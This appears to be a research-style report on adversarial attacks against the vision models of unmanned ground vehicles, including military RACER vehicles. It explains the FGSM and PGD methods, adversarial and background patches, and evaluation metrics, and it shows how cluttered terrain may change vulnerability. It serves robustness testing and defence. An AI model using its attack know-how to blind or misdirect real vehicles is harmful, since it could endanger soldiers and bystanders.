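# Adversarial Vulnerability of Unmanned Ground Vehicle Vision in Cluttered Scenes

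## How a ground robot uses its cameras and what an adversarial change does

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no crew aboard, driven by its own software, a remote operator, or both. Armies test UGVs for scouting, mine clearing and supply, and the same driving software has uses in farming, mining and disaster response. Many UGVs carry cameras. Neural networks trained on labelled pictures process the camera images to give the driving software the information it needs about nearby objects and the ground ahead.

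Someone who knows how one of those networks computes its output can make the output wrong by altering an image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. This alteration is called an adversarial perturbation, and unlike random noise, it is chosen to cause an error. A printed pattern on or beside an object, called an adversarial patch, can have the same effect without anyone changing the image file. UGVs work in clutter, meaning background content that hides, touches or resembles what the model must find, such as foliage, shadows and rubble. A network's output for one object depends partly on the pixels around it, so clutter can change how an attack works.

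### From the image to the wheels

Suppose a UGV is climbing a track through tall grass, with a shrub on one side and a half-hidden log ahead. Its two cameras, mounted a short distance apart, each take a picture at the same moment.

An object detector processes one of the pictures and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("person", "vehicle", "log") and a confidence score. A second network performs semantic segmentation, assigning a class such as grass, trail or obstacle to every pixel. Neither output contains distances, so the software matches points between the left and right pictures and measures how far each point has shifted sideways. Depth equals the focal length times the gap between the cameras, divided by the shift. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres, a shift of 30 pixels means 10 metres and a shift of 6 pixels means 50 metres. A one-pixel error matters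 more at long range. Measuring 29 pixels instead of 30 changes the estimate from 10 metres to 10.3, while measuring 5 instead of 6 changes it from 50 metres to 60.

Labels and distances then go into a cost map, a grid that assigns each patch of ground a penalty for crossing it. Short grass might have a penalty of 1, tall grass 3 and shrub 15, with rock off limits. A planner searches the grid for the route to the goal with the lowest total penalty, and a controller turns that route into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats as new images arrive, many times a second. Some networks estimate the penalties directly, without named classes, but most designs follow roughly this order.

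An error early in the chain can therefore change where the vehicle goes. A direct route across four cells of shrub has a cost of 60, so the planner chooses a detour across 20 cells of short grass, which has a cost of 20. If the shrub is mislabelled as tall grass, the cost of the direct route falls to 12, and the vehicle drives into the shrub even though the planner and controller are working as designed. The opposite error, an obstacle label on open ground, makes the vehicle stop or take an unnecessary detour. Many wrong pixels have no effect because they lie in the sky or on ground the vehicle would not have crossed.

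Cameras are rarely the only sensors on a ground robot. Army Technology lists lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar, stereo camera pairs, colour and infrared cameras, event sensors and inertial sensors on one family of off-road test vehicles. Lidar might often catch an attacked camera model's mistakes on a road, but there is a particular reason to doubt that it would do so off-road.

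### Driving without a road

Software can assume a good deal about a road in advance. A road has an edge, usually lane markings, and a surface meant for driving, and most things that stand up from that surface should be avoided. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, describes on-road software on its *RACER* programme page as working in well-structured, highly predictable environments with limited obstacles. It gives the complexity of off-road terrain as one reason military off-road driving has lagged behind.

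Noca, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *COARSE*, a terrain segmentation paper from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and EPFL, that off-road geometric mapping cannot separate solid obstacles from those that only look solid, such as tall grass, bushes and puddles. Grass and a bank of earth may produce lidar returns with much the same height and outline, so the vehicle needs the camera's label to distinguish them. If the system lets the label overrule the geometry, which is the label's purpose, then falsely labeling a log as "grass" can also cancel a correct lidar warning.

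Labels are less certain off-road than on a road. Noca and colleagues sort terrain into nine classes: ground, trail, grass, water, sky, dry vegetation, lush vegetation, wall-like objects and diverse obstacles. There is no clear line between trail and ground or between grass and dry vegetation, so two careful annotators may draw the boundary differently. Passability also depends on the vehicle. A buggy may cross a bush that would stop a small tracked robot, even though the bush looks the same in the image.

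### What these vehicles now do on their own

DARPA's RACER programme (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) is behind many of the current off-road vehicles. It began in 2021 with the aim of driving off-road at least as fast as a human driver could. *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2022) described one team's vehicle crossing a field through high grass, over rocks and ruts, while avoiding trees, ditches and lakes. In a later experiment, according to Army Technology, teams completed more than 55 driverless runs of roughly four to 11 miles, at up to 25 miles per hour. At that speed a vehicle covers 50 metres in about four and a half seconds, so it captures few images in the time it has to correct a mistake.

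The programme mainly produced software. *RACER's finish line* (DARPA, 2026) describes a collection of algorithms, datasets and neural networks that users can install on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors, and that needs neither GPS nor a route mapped in advance. In October 2025, an Army engineer brigade paired a heavy RACER vehicle with a rocket-projected line charge for clearing minefields. A month later, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment sent smaller RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during an exercise.

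According to DARPA, the software predicts terrain it cannot yet observe, such as the far side of a crest, and drives more cautiously when its uncertainty rises. A wrong label assigned with high confidence would not trigger this safeguard. The programme manager, Stuart Young, says that retraining a model for new terrain used to take weeks and now takes a day. Attack test results describe the model that was tested, so a vehicle retrained overnight runs a model with no test results of its own.

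The most recent public trial took place on 15 October 2026 at Fort Knox, Kentucky. US European Command requested it to learn whether autonomous vehicles could go ahead of American troops and find enemy forces. Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, report that four RACER vehicles took part. Satellite imagery first indicated where a target might be. One vehicle drove up a hill while the others waited, detected a possible target halfway up and stopped. Two more came forward in support, and a simulated rocket strike then hit a target about 300 yards away.

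The vehicles moved, detected and tracked targets on their own, but a human operator "has to approve any type of engagement", according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish retelling of the Army's account, adds that the operator received each detection as a cropped image from the robot's camera and, for the route, only had to mark out a grid over a passable corridor. The vehicles then read the terrain with their own sensors.

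That approval guards against false detections. If a decoy or a pattern in the foliage triggers one, the operator can look at the crop and reject it. But if the detector misses a target, the operator gets no crop to review. No one approves the terrain labels that steer the vehicle up the hill, either. OKDIARIO notes that no figures for hits, misses or response times have come out, so it is unknown how often the detector made false detections or missed targets at Fort Knox. The trial is good evidence of what the vehicles can do when things go well, but none of the three reports mentions an attempt to deceive the cameras.

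### The attack as a search within a budget

A digital image is a long list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Call the list x, the correct answer y and the network f. During training, a loss function L measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

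maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make. Yan and Yin (2025) set out the problem in this form in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, a survey of a decade of such work. They also distinguish untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one, such as labeling the pixels of a ditch "trail". In an older formulation, the attacker looks for the smallest change that causes an error. This gives each image its own distance to failure instead of a pass or fail at a fixed budget.

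The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. Two norms are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L-infinity limit of ε lets the attack alter every value in the image by up to ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, which can be spread thinly across the image or concentrated in one place.

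A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 values, each scaled here from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attack change every value by up to about 0.03, and using it in full gives a change with an L2 size of about 30. Although 3 is a larger number than 0.03, an L2 budget of 3 spread evenly changes each value by only about 0.003, less than one step on the usual 256-level scale. The same L2 budget could instead move nine values from one end of the scale to the other. "Epsilon = 8" therefore doesn't specify the size of a change unless the report also gives the norm and the pixel scale.

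### Why a small change can have a large effect

A linear scorer with 10,000 inputs is much simpler than a neural network but is enough to show the mechanism. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and reports "obstacle" if the total is above zero. The weights are positive or negative, with a mean absolute value of 0.01. The attacker may change each input by 0.01.

The worst change is easy to find. To lower the score, decrease every input that has a positive weight and increase every input that has a negative one. Each input then pushes the total in the same direction, by 0.01 times its weight, and the whole shift is

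10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

A score of 0.4 in favour of "obstacle" becomes −0.6, so the robot no longer detects the obstacle, even though no input has changed by more than one hundredth of its range.

If the direction of each change is random and its size is still 0.01, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so most of the effect cancels. The shift that remains grows with the square root of the number of inputs, not with the number itself. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift (one standard deviation) is 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of the deliberate shift. Weights of uneven size raise this slightly, to about 0.0125 if they follow a normal distribution. With a million inputs and weights of equal size, the deliberate shift would be a thousand times the typical random one.

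Testers cannot substitute sensor noise for an attack, however much noise a model tolerates. A camera model may pass every noise test and still fail when an attacker chooses whether to raise or lower each pixel value, even with the same limit on pixel changes.

### The gradient-sign attack and PGD

A neural network is approximately linear for small enough changes to an image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image then acts like a linear model's weights. For each pixel value, it gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and how steeply. Training already computes gradients for the network's weights, and the same procedure, extended one step further back, gives them for the pixels. For this, the attacker needs either full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack) or a substitute model that resembles it.

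The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the linear example literally. It computes the gradient once, discards the sizes, keeps the signs and moves every value by the whole budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Under an L-infinity budget, this step is the best possible one if the network is linear across the whole neighbourhood. It requires one forward pass and one backward pass. However, the gradient is computed at the starting image. By the time every pixel has moved by ε, the loss may have curved away from the linear estimate, so the step can overshoot or head in a poor direction.

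Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single leap with many short steps and checks the direction each time:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values within the valid pixel range.
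5. Go back to the second step, for a fixed number of rounds or until the model fails.

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, the attack may move a pixel value of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale anywhere between 92 and 108. Starting from the original image, the value reaches 108 after four steps if the gradient keeps pointing upwards. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient's sign flips at the sixth step because other pixels have changed, the value drops to 106, a correction that FGSM cannot make. Under an L2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its L2 size exceeds ε.

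Yan and Yin call PGD the de facto effective gradient-based attack in practice. Any failure it finds is real for that model and image, but its search can miss failures. An attack with more steps, a different start or a different loss may succeed where one PGD run does not, so accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst change within the budget.

The same method can be used against the models on a UGV by changing the loss. For segmentation, the attacker usually adds up or averages the loss over all pixels, and for a detector, over the boxes and their classes. An average over pixels rewards an attack more for causing errors across large areas of grass than for erasing one small log. Yan and Yin class both FGSM and PGD as digital attacks, which alter the pixel values after the camera has recorded them. A patch in the scene has to work through the lens, at changing distances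 and in changing light, and its area is limited instead of the change to each pixel.

### Measuring the damage

Intersection over union (IoU) measures segmentation accuracy. For one class, it is the number of pixels that both belong to the class and are assigned to it by the model, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions. Missed pixels and wrongly assigned pixels both lower the score. If a log covers 100 pixels and the model marks 90 pixels as log, 80 of them correctly, the union is 100 + 90 − 80 = 110 pixels and the IoU is 80/110, or about 0.73.

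Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the average of this figure over all classes. Noca and colleagues report it, without any attack, for four models on two public off-road image sets, RELLIS-3D and RUGD. With full pixel labels for training, the models scored between 64.2 and 72.2 per cent on RELLIS-3D and between 53.3 and 67.1 per cent on RUGD. When the same models were trained on only 300 coarsely labelled images per set, the scores fell to between 52.1 and 56.5 per cent on RELLIS-3D and between 43.6 and 50.0 per cent on RUGD. The change in training data lowered the clean scores by roughly 9 to 20 points, but the drop cannot be attributed to image count or label quality alone because both changed. A score under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the same model's clean score.

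The average can also hide a serious failure in one class. Suppose that eight of nine terrain classes each have an IoU of 0.75 and the obstacle class has 0.60, for an mIoU of 0.73. An attack reduces the obstacle class to 0.10 and leaves the others unchanged. The mIoU falls by only five or six points, to 0.68, which looks like a mild loss even though the vehicle has almost stopped detecting obstacles. Anyone judging a test should therefore ask for the IoU of each class.

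Detectors need a different score because they output a list of boxes with varying confidence. Mean average precision (mAP) accounts for missed objects, false detections and box placement. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with the true box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. The evaluator goes through the boxes from most to least confident and records the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) each time another true object is found. For example, if there are four vehicles and the five ranked boxes are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong, the precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75. The fourth vehicle is never detected and contributes zero, so the average precision is 2.75/4, or 0.69. mAP is the mean of the average precision over all classes. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the precision values and in whether they average over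 several IoU thresholds, so two mAP values are comparable only if they were computed under the same rules.

Attack success rate is the share of a model's correctly handled cases that go wrong when the attack is added. If a model gets 160 of 200 clean images right and 40 of those 160 go wrong under attack, the rate is 40/160, or 25 per cent. If the other 40 images are wrong both with and without the attack, counting every error gives 80/200, or 40 per cent, which includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. The definition doesn't specify whether a case is an image, an object or a complete run past an object. This matters because a patch that hides a vehicle in 25 per cent of single frames may never hide it for a whole approach.

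## How clutter affects vulnerability

The statement that clutter makes a camera model vulnerable can mean two things. The model may make more mistakes among bushes and rubble than on open ground, with no attacker involved. Or the same attack may reduce its accuracy more in clutter than on open ground. In either case, an attacked model would score low in clutter, so it is easy to mistake evidence for one for evidence for the other. A tester has to separate them because better training data might fix an ordinary weakness in clutter and still leave the model open to attack.

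### Telling the two claims apart

Suppose a tester shows a detector 100 vehicles on open ground and 100 in scrub, first without an adversarial patch and then with one. The counts below are invented, and they assume that the detector never finds a vehicle with the patch that it missed without it.

| | Open ground | Scrub |
|---|---|---|
| Found without the patch | 90 | 60 |
| Found with the patch | 63 | 36 |
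| Lost to the patch | 27 | 24 |
| Attack success rate | 30% | 40% |

With the patch, the detector finds 27 fewer vehicles in scrub than on open ground. Without it, the gap is 30, so the whole difference existed before the attack. The patch hides slightly fewer vehicles in scrub (24, against 27 on open ground), but a larger share of those the detector could otherwise find. Whether the attack does more harm in clutter depends on the measure, so a tester should choose the measure before seeing the results and report all four counts, with and without the patch on each terrain.

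Patch researchers have run into the same problem indoors. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that the error rate under attack doesn't account for how well the model does without interference. In that experiment, the detector often reported a bottle when no patch was present. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) subtracts the failure rate without the patch from the failure rate with it, for the same range of views, and calls the result attack gain. In the table above, attack gain is the "lost to the patch" row, which is 27 points on open ground and 24 in scrub.

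There is reasonable evidence, most of it indirect, that vision models perform worse in clutter even without an attack. There is much less evidence that attacks reduce their performance more in clutter, and that claim relies mainly on four arguments about how the models work.

### The background as evidence for the object

Most modern detectors process the whole image in one pass. By the last layers of the network, the score for one box can depend on pixels almost anywhere in the image. If boats in the training images usually float on water, the network learns to treat water as evidence of a boat. This helps when an object is small or half hidden, but it also means someone can change an object's score without touching the object.

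In a linear model, background pixels can together shift the score more than the object's pixels can, even if each has little weight. For example, an object of 40 by 40 pixels covers 1,600 pixels of a 640 by 480 image, which leaves 305,600 pixels of background, or 191 for each object pixel. An L-infinity budget lets every pixel change by up to the same amount. If each background pixel has a hundredth of the weight of an object pixel, the background can therefore shift the score 191 × 0.01 = 1.9 times as much as the object can.

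The ratio changes quickly with the size of the object. At half the distance, the object measures 80 by 80 pixels, and the background can shift the score only 0.47 times as much as the object can. If foliage hides half of the object at the original distance, 800 pixels remain visible and the ratio rises to 3.8. The ratio also depends on the type of budget. With an L2 budget, an attack on the background alone can shift the score only 0.14 times (0.01 × √191) as much as an equally large attack on the object alone.

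The illustration treats the network as linear, which real networks are not, and its figure of one hundredth is an assumption. It also counts all background pixels equally, so a patch of clear sky counts as much as a thicket of the same size. Clutter would change the result only if it hid part of the object or if the network gave leaves and rubble more weight than sky. A pixel count is not enough to calculate either effect.

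### Patches that never touch the object

Background patches date back at least to *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018), which describes attacks on eight detectors that transferred very little between single-stage and two-stage designs. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues gave the clearest early demonstration in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019), where they tried to make a detector miss one class of object at a time by placing a patch in the corner of the picture.

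They used YOLOv2, a fast object detector at the time, and PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. The patch measured 100 by 100 pixels in a 416 by 416 image, just under 6 per cent of the area, and was always at the top left. For each class, they kept only the pictures in which no object of that class overlapped the patch. They also deleted false detections at the patch itself, so that the score could fall only if the detector missed real objects elsewhere.

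A separate patch for each picture lowered mAP from 76.0 to 55.4 per cent. A white patch, a patch of random noise and a cut-out of an unrelated object each left mAP within half a point of the clean score, so the drop came from the optimised pattern and not from the presence of something in the corner. Saha and colleagues also trained a single patch for each class on half the pictures and tested it on the other half, where it lowered mAP by about as much (76.9 to 56.2 per cent). On KITTI, a set of road scenes filmed from a car, such patches cut average precision from 59.0 to 31.8 per cent for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 per cent for people.

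One of their comparisons supports the explanation. They rebuilt the detector with filters one pixel wide in its later layers, which stops those layers from combining information across the picture. The mAP was then 59.6 per cent with or without the patch. But the unmodified detector scored 76.9 per cent on the same clean pictures, so shutting out context lowered mAP by about 17 points, nearly as much as the attack did.

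Saha and colleagues did not sort their pictures by clutter, but their results by class offer weak evidence against the idea that clutter helps such an attack. The largest losses in the per-picture test were for trains (35 points), aeroplanes (34), and cows and birds (31 each). Dining tables lost 5 points, bicycles and chairs about 10, and bottles 11. Aeroplanes and birds often appear against plain sky, while chairs and bottles usually stand among other things. The classes also differ in size, shape and much else, so clutter may not explain the differences in loss.

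### Replacing the whole background

Later attacks changed much more of the picture. In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) kept the main object of a photograph and used an image generator to replace the background. Ordinary new backgrounds lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by an average of 13.6 per cent compared with an earlier background-editing method. Backgrounds optimised to cause errors lowered it by 68.7 per cent. Detectors and segmentation models were less affected than classifiers. These figures are not comparable with the results of a PGD attack, because the changes to the background pixels had no size limit.

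The choice of photographs matters when applying these results off-road. Malik and colleagues began with 30,000 photographs that an ensemble of models classified correctly. They dropped those without a distinct boundary between object and background, then those in which their software could not cut out the object cleanly, leaving 5,505. One of these steps would probably have removed a photograph of a log in long grass.

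Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Anything*, went further and trained one background pattern to hide every kind of object. They kept the labelled objects in each picture from COCO, a large set of everyday scenes, replaced everything else with the pattern, and ran 19 detectors on the resulting images. They also ran a control with random noise as the background, which changes how the headline figures should be interpreted. The scores below are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the optimised pattern in each row was built with full knowledge of that row's detector.

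| Detector | Original background | Random noise | Optimised pattern | Share of the loss that noise alone caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 0.689 | 0.593 | 0.261 | 22% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.590 | 0.474 | 0.385 | 57% |
| Swin Transformer | 0.681 | 0.594 | 0.567 | 76% |
| SSD | 0.354 | 0.265 | 0.252 | 87% |

Optimising the pattern clearly matters for YOLOv5x, which had the paper's largest drop, but for SSD and the Swin Transformer most of the loss came from removing the real background. Lian and colleagues describe transfer to other detectors as good, but the same caution applies. The pattern built on YOLOv5x brought Faster R-CNN down to 0.450, while random noise alone brought it down to 0.474. A tester who compares an attacked background only with the clean picture will attribute to the attack losses that any strange background would cause.

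The pattern did better on a real object. Lian and colleagues put a bottle in front of an LED screen, filmed it and counted the frames in which each detector found it. The Swin Transformer found the bottle in 99 per cent of frames with noise on the screen and in 4 per cent with the pattern built for that detector. For YOLOv5x the figures were 85 per cent and zero. These results are strong, but the test used one isolated object in front of a lit screen that filled its surroundings, which is very different from natural clutter such as a hedgerow.

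Lian and colleagues found that the objects the digital attack failed to hide were mostly those among other objects, such as a phone in front of people, passengers in a bus and items scattered on a table. They suggest that this partly explains why the bottle was easier to hide than objects in the photographs. The method may account for some of these failures. The attack left every labelled object intact, so in a crowded picture the pattern covered less of the area next to the target. A person among bushes would not have that protection if the attacker could also alter the bushes.

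The 2019 patch study and *Attack Anything* both tested detectors that are now outdated. YOLOv2 is many generations old, and the Swin Transformer and YOLOv5 have newer successors. The two studies remain useful because they show that detectors can depend on the background strongly enough for an attacker to exploit it. The more recent work measures that dependence directly, without an attacker.

### Context without an attacker

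In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors, including the recent YOLO26 and RF-DETR, on COCO pictures with altered surroundings. In the most relevant experiment, they took pictures of a single object and moved the object onto photographs of other places, which they had filtered to contain nothing a detector would recognise.

They ordered the new backgrounds by compatibility, a score from −1 to 1. It compares how often an object and a type of scene occur together with how often they would by chance. A pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about zero with a pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

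On the new backgrounds, the number of missed objects rose by between 90 per cent (Deformable DETR) and 227 per cent (Faster R-CNN), while false detections fell by 33 to 61 per cent. The detectors mostly missed objects instead of mislabelling them. Zlotnikov and colleagues then checked whether the detectors had still produced boxes for the missed objects, but with confidence scores too low to count. In the least compatible fifth of backgrounds, the share of objects with any candidate box in roughly the right place fell by 22.5 per cent, while the average confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3 per cent. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would therefore recover only some of the misses.

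For a UGV, missing an object is usually a worse error than a false detection, and average precision can understate misses. On the new backgrounds, YOLO26 lost the least average precision of the five detectors, yet its misses rose by 159 per cent.

The detectors did best when object and scene occurred together about as often as chance would predict, and worse when their compatibility was much lower or higher. Pasting an object into a picture could itself cause errors, so Zlotnikov and colleagues also sorted 36,335 objects in unaltered COCO pictures by the same compatibility score. Average precision was 23 to 35 per cent lower in the least compatible fifth than in the middle fifth, and 6 to 14 per cent lower in the most compatible fifth. This agrees with the results from the pasted pictures, although rare pairings in real photographs may also involve smaller or less visible objects.

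None of this measures clutter. A crowded harbour may be a more common setting for a boat than a bare desert, but compatibility doesn't measure whether a background hides an object, touches it or looks like it. In another *ContextShift* test, Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced the background with a single flat colour, which removes all clutter. Misses rose by an average of 13 per cent, although at least one detector improved slightly. An unfamiliar background can therefore worsen detection whether or not it is cluttered.

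The dependence on context comes at least partly from the training data. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO after adding about 11,000 pictures, roughly 9 per cent of the original set, in which they had moved an object, resized it, turned it or put it in new surroundings. Misses on ordinary pictures fell by 9 to 21 per cent, depending on the kind of change. They did not attack the retrained detectors, so the experiment does not show whether a model that relies less on context also resists a background attack.

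### Small margins between similar terrain

For terrain segmentation, the more obvious worry is that some classes look alike. A segmentation network gives every pixel one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. If those scores belong to "grass" and "bush" and the margin is small, a small change to the image is enough to switch the pixel's label.

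In the linear scorer of the previous section, the absolute weights added up to 100, so changing every input by 0.01 could shift the score by 1.0. The smallest change per input that can reduce a margin to zero is the margin divided by that sum. This is 0.004 for a margin of 0.4 and 0.001 for a margin of 0.1.

However, the relevant weights are the differences between the weights for "grass" and those for "bush". If the network scores two similar classes similarly, many of these differences are small. If their sizes add up to 25 instead of 100, overcoming the margin of 0.1 takes a change of 0.004, the same as for the clear pixel, so the ambiguous pixel is no easier to attack. But a network that has learned to separate similar-looking classes by some faint detail may put large weights on that detail, which increases the sum. Ambiguity lowers the margin, but testing is needed to determine how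 it affects the size of the change needed to cause an error.

Choi and An (2026), in *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation*, attribute much of the difficulty of off-road scenes to overlapping colour and texture, hidden structures and disagreement between annotators. They sorted the labels of RUGD and RELLIS-3D into six groups and compared 15 models without any attack. On RELLIS-3D, which a UGV recorded, IoU ranged from 86 to 96 per cent for the group containing sky and unlabelled areas, but from 9 to 56 per cent for the group containing mud and rubble. Their own model had the best average, 75.4 per cent, but reached only 37 per cent on mud and rubble.

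These figures show that models struggle with certain terrain even without an attack. They do not prove that the margins are small, because Choi and An did not measure margins, and mud and rubble may also be rare in the training images. The figures also show how the choice of labels can hide errors. Grass, dirt, gravel and sand form a single group for RUGD, so confusing them does not lower a model's score, and neither would an attack that made the model label gravel as grass.

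### Features that predict well and break easily

A model with a large margin can still be easy to attack if the margin rests on fragile evidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument. It defines a feature as any pattern in the pixels that correlates with the correct label, and calls a feature robust if it still predicts the label after any change within the budget. Other features predict the label well in ordinary pictures, but a tiny change can make them indicate the wrong label. Training rewards a network for accuracy and not for robustness, so the network learns both kinds.

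"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help classify ordinary pictures. The researchers altered each training picture slightly so that an existing network would assign it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. For example, a picture of a dog with an invisible perturbation towards "cat" was labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone, and it classified unaltered test pictures far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that really do go with the new classes, even though people can't see them.

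The experiment used standard photograph collections, so applying its result to clutter is conjecture. On open ground, a vehicle has an outline, a shadow and a clear contact with the ground, and it takes a large change to erase them. Scrub may hide the outline, forcing the network to rely more on fine texture and the surroundings. If those are the fragile features, the same attack budget will do more damage in scrub. This explanation is plausible and can be tested. If it is right, a model's robustness should fall as more of the outline disappears, even among pictures it classifies with equal confidence. It also suggests that a high clean score in clutter is not reassuring by itself, because fragile features can produce one.

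### Why more robust training needs more data

The obvious response is to train the model on attacked images until it stops using fragile features, but this may require more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a simple problem in which a classifier must tell apart two classes, each a cloud of random points around a centre. With a suitable amount of spread, one labelled example is enough for low error on unaltered points. Keeping the error low when an attacker can change every coordinate slightly requires a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates.

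Choi and An resize RUGD pictures to 300 by 375 pixels. With three colour channels, each picture has 337,500 values, and the square root of that is about 580. The theorem shows that a data set can be large enough for ordinary accuracy and far too small for robustness. A terrain model does not necessarily need 580 times as many pictures, because real images are nothing like two round clouds and the theorem leaves out constants and a logarithmic term.

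Off-road datasets provide limited training data. Labelling every pixel is slow, and Noca and colleagues trained on as few as 300 coarsely labelled images per dataset because detailed labels are expensive. Choi and An note that RELLIS-3D consists of long sequences with recurring terrain, so its frames contain less independent information than the same number of unrelated frames would. Clutter increases the variety the examples must cover, since the same log can lie under any arrangement of leaves and shadows.

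This argument concerns how hard the weakness is to remove through training. It suggests that adversarial training on uncluttered scenes may not carry over to cluttered ones, so a tester should check a defence in both. It does not imply that an attack will harm a model without adversarial training more in clutter than in the open.

### When clutter works against the attacker

A physical patch has to appear to the camera roughly as its designer intended, and a cluttered outdoor scene can prevent this in many ways. Grass can cover part of the pattern. A vehicle on rough ground pitches and rolls, so the patch appears at angles the designer may not have planned for.

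*Breaking the Illusion* (2024) reports some limits of a patch that suppresses detections near it. The patch still worked when tilted up to 40 degrees away from the camera, but not when rotated more than 20 degrees in the image plane. In digital trials, it stopped working at about 400 pixels from the object. It also weakened when the image was bright enough for pixel values to reach their maximum. Glare also occurred in desert patch trials (see "Testing physical patterns in the field").

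Yuan and Zhang measured how viewpoint affected printed patches stuck to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book. They took about 305 pictures of each object from different positions. The patches fooled an image classifier in 45 per cent of the pictures overall. From less than a metre away, the rate was 63 per cent when the camera faced the patch almost squarely and 0.2 per cent when it was more than 45 degrees to one side. Beyond three metres, the rate was between 20 and 25 per cent. At one to three metres, however, the patches worked in 67 per cent of the pictures from the steepest angles. With only seven objects, one or two unusual ones can produce an irregular result like this.

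Surrounding objects can also help reveal an attack. A detector that reports a boat in the middle of a forest has probably made a mistake, and some defences look for such mismatches, as "Choosing a defence and checking that it works" explains. An attacker can avoid the mismatch by changing the surroundings too. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022) did this with digital perturbations in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*. To make a detector label a bird as a table, for example, they also made it label a second bird as a chair, because tables and chairs often appear together. Against detectors whose internals they did not use, altering other objects as well as the target raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points on average, compared with altering the target alone. Clutter can therefore help an attacker by providing more objects to alter.

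Conditions that disrupt an attack may also disrupt the camera model. In one experiment in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a car approached an altered stop sign in severe sun glare, and its perception system gave no reliable reading of the sign within the safety margin. The glare may have made the alteration more effective, or it may have overwhelmed the camera. The approach is equally unsafe in both cases, but any claim about the attack depends on which one occurred, and determining that requires runs with the glare alone and with the alteration alone.

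### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have varied only clutter on a UGV while keeping the attack fixed. Yuan and Zhang come closest, keeping one patch fixed and subtracting the failures that occur without it, but their scenes are household objects, signs and city streets, which differ in far more than clutter. The Kaiserslautern segmentation study (see "Testing terrain segmentation with digital attacks") concerns terrain but does not isolate clutter either. For now, it is a reasonable hypothesis that attacks degrade a UGV's vision model more in clutter, though some evidence points against it.

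The missing test would add clutter in steps while keeping the object, camera positions and light the same. It would treat vegetation that hides the object separately from vegetation that hides the patch, since the two should have opposite effects. It would also include a plain pattern the same size as the patch, and the random-noise results in *Attack Anything* show why this is needed.

"Keeping the attack fixed" also needs a definition. With a printed patch, it means using the same sheet in every scene, so the result applies only to that sheet. An attacker who designs a new patch for scrub may do better there than one who reuses a patch designed for open ground. With PGD, the perturbation is new for every image, but the budget, number of steps and loss stay fixed. This comes closer to measuring the model's own vulnerability.

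The test would also have to be larger than many patch trials. In the invented table at the start of this section, the attack success rate was 30 per cent on open ground and 40 per cent in scrub. With 100 independent vehicles in each setting, the 95 per cent margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 16 points, so the result would be compatible with no difference. About 250 vehicles in each setting would reduce the margin to 10 points. Consecutive frames of the same vehicle do not count as separate vehicles.

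## Choosing the attacker and the failure to test

Before collecting images, a tester has to decide which attacker to imitate and which failure to count. Security researchers call the description of the attacker a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, defines it by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

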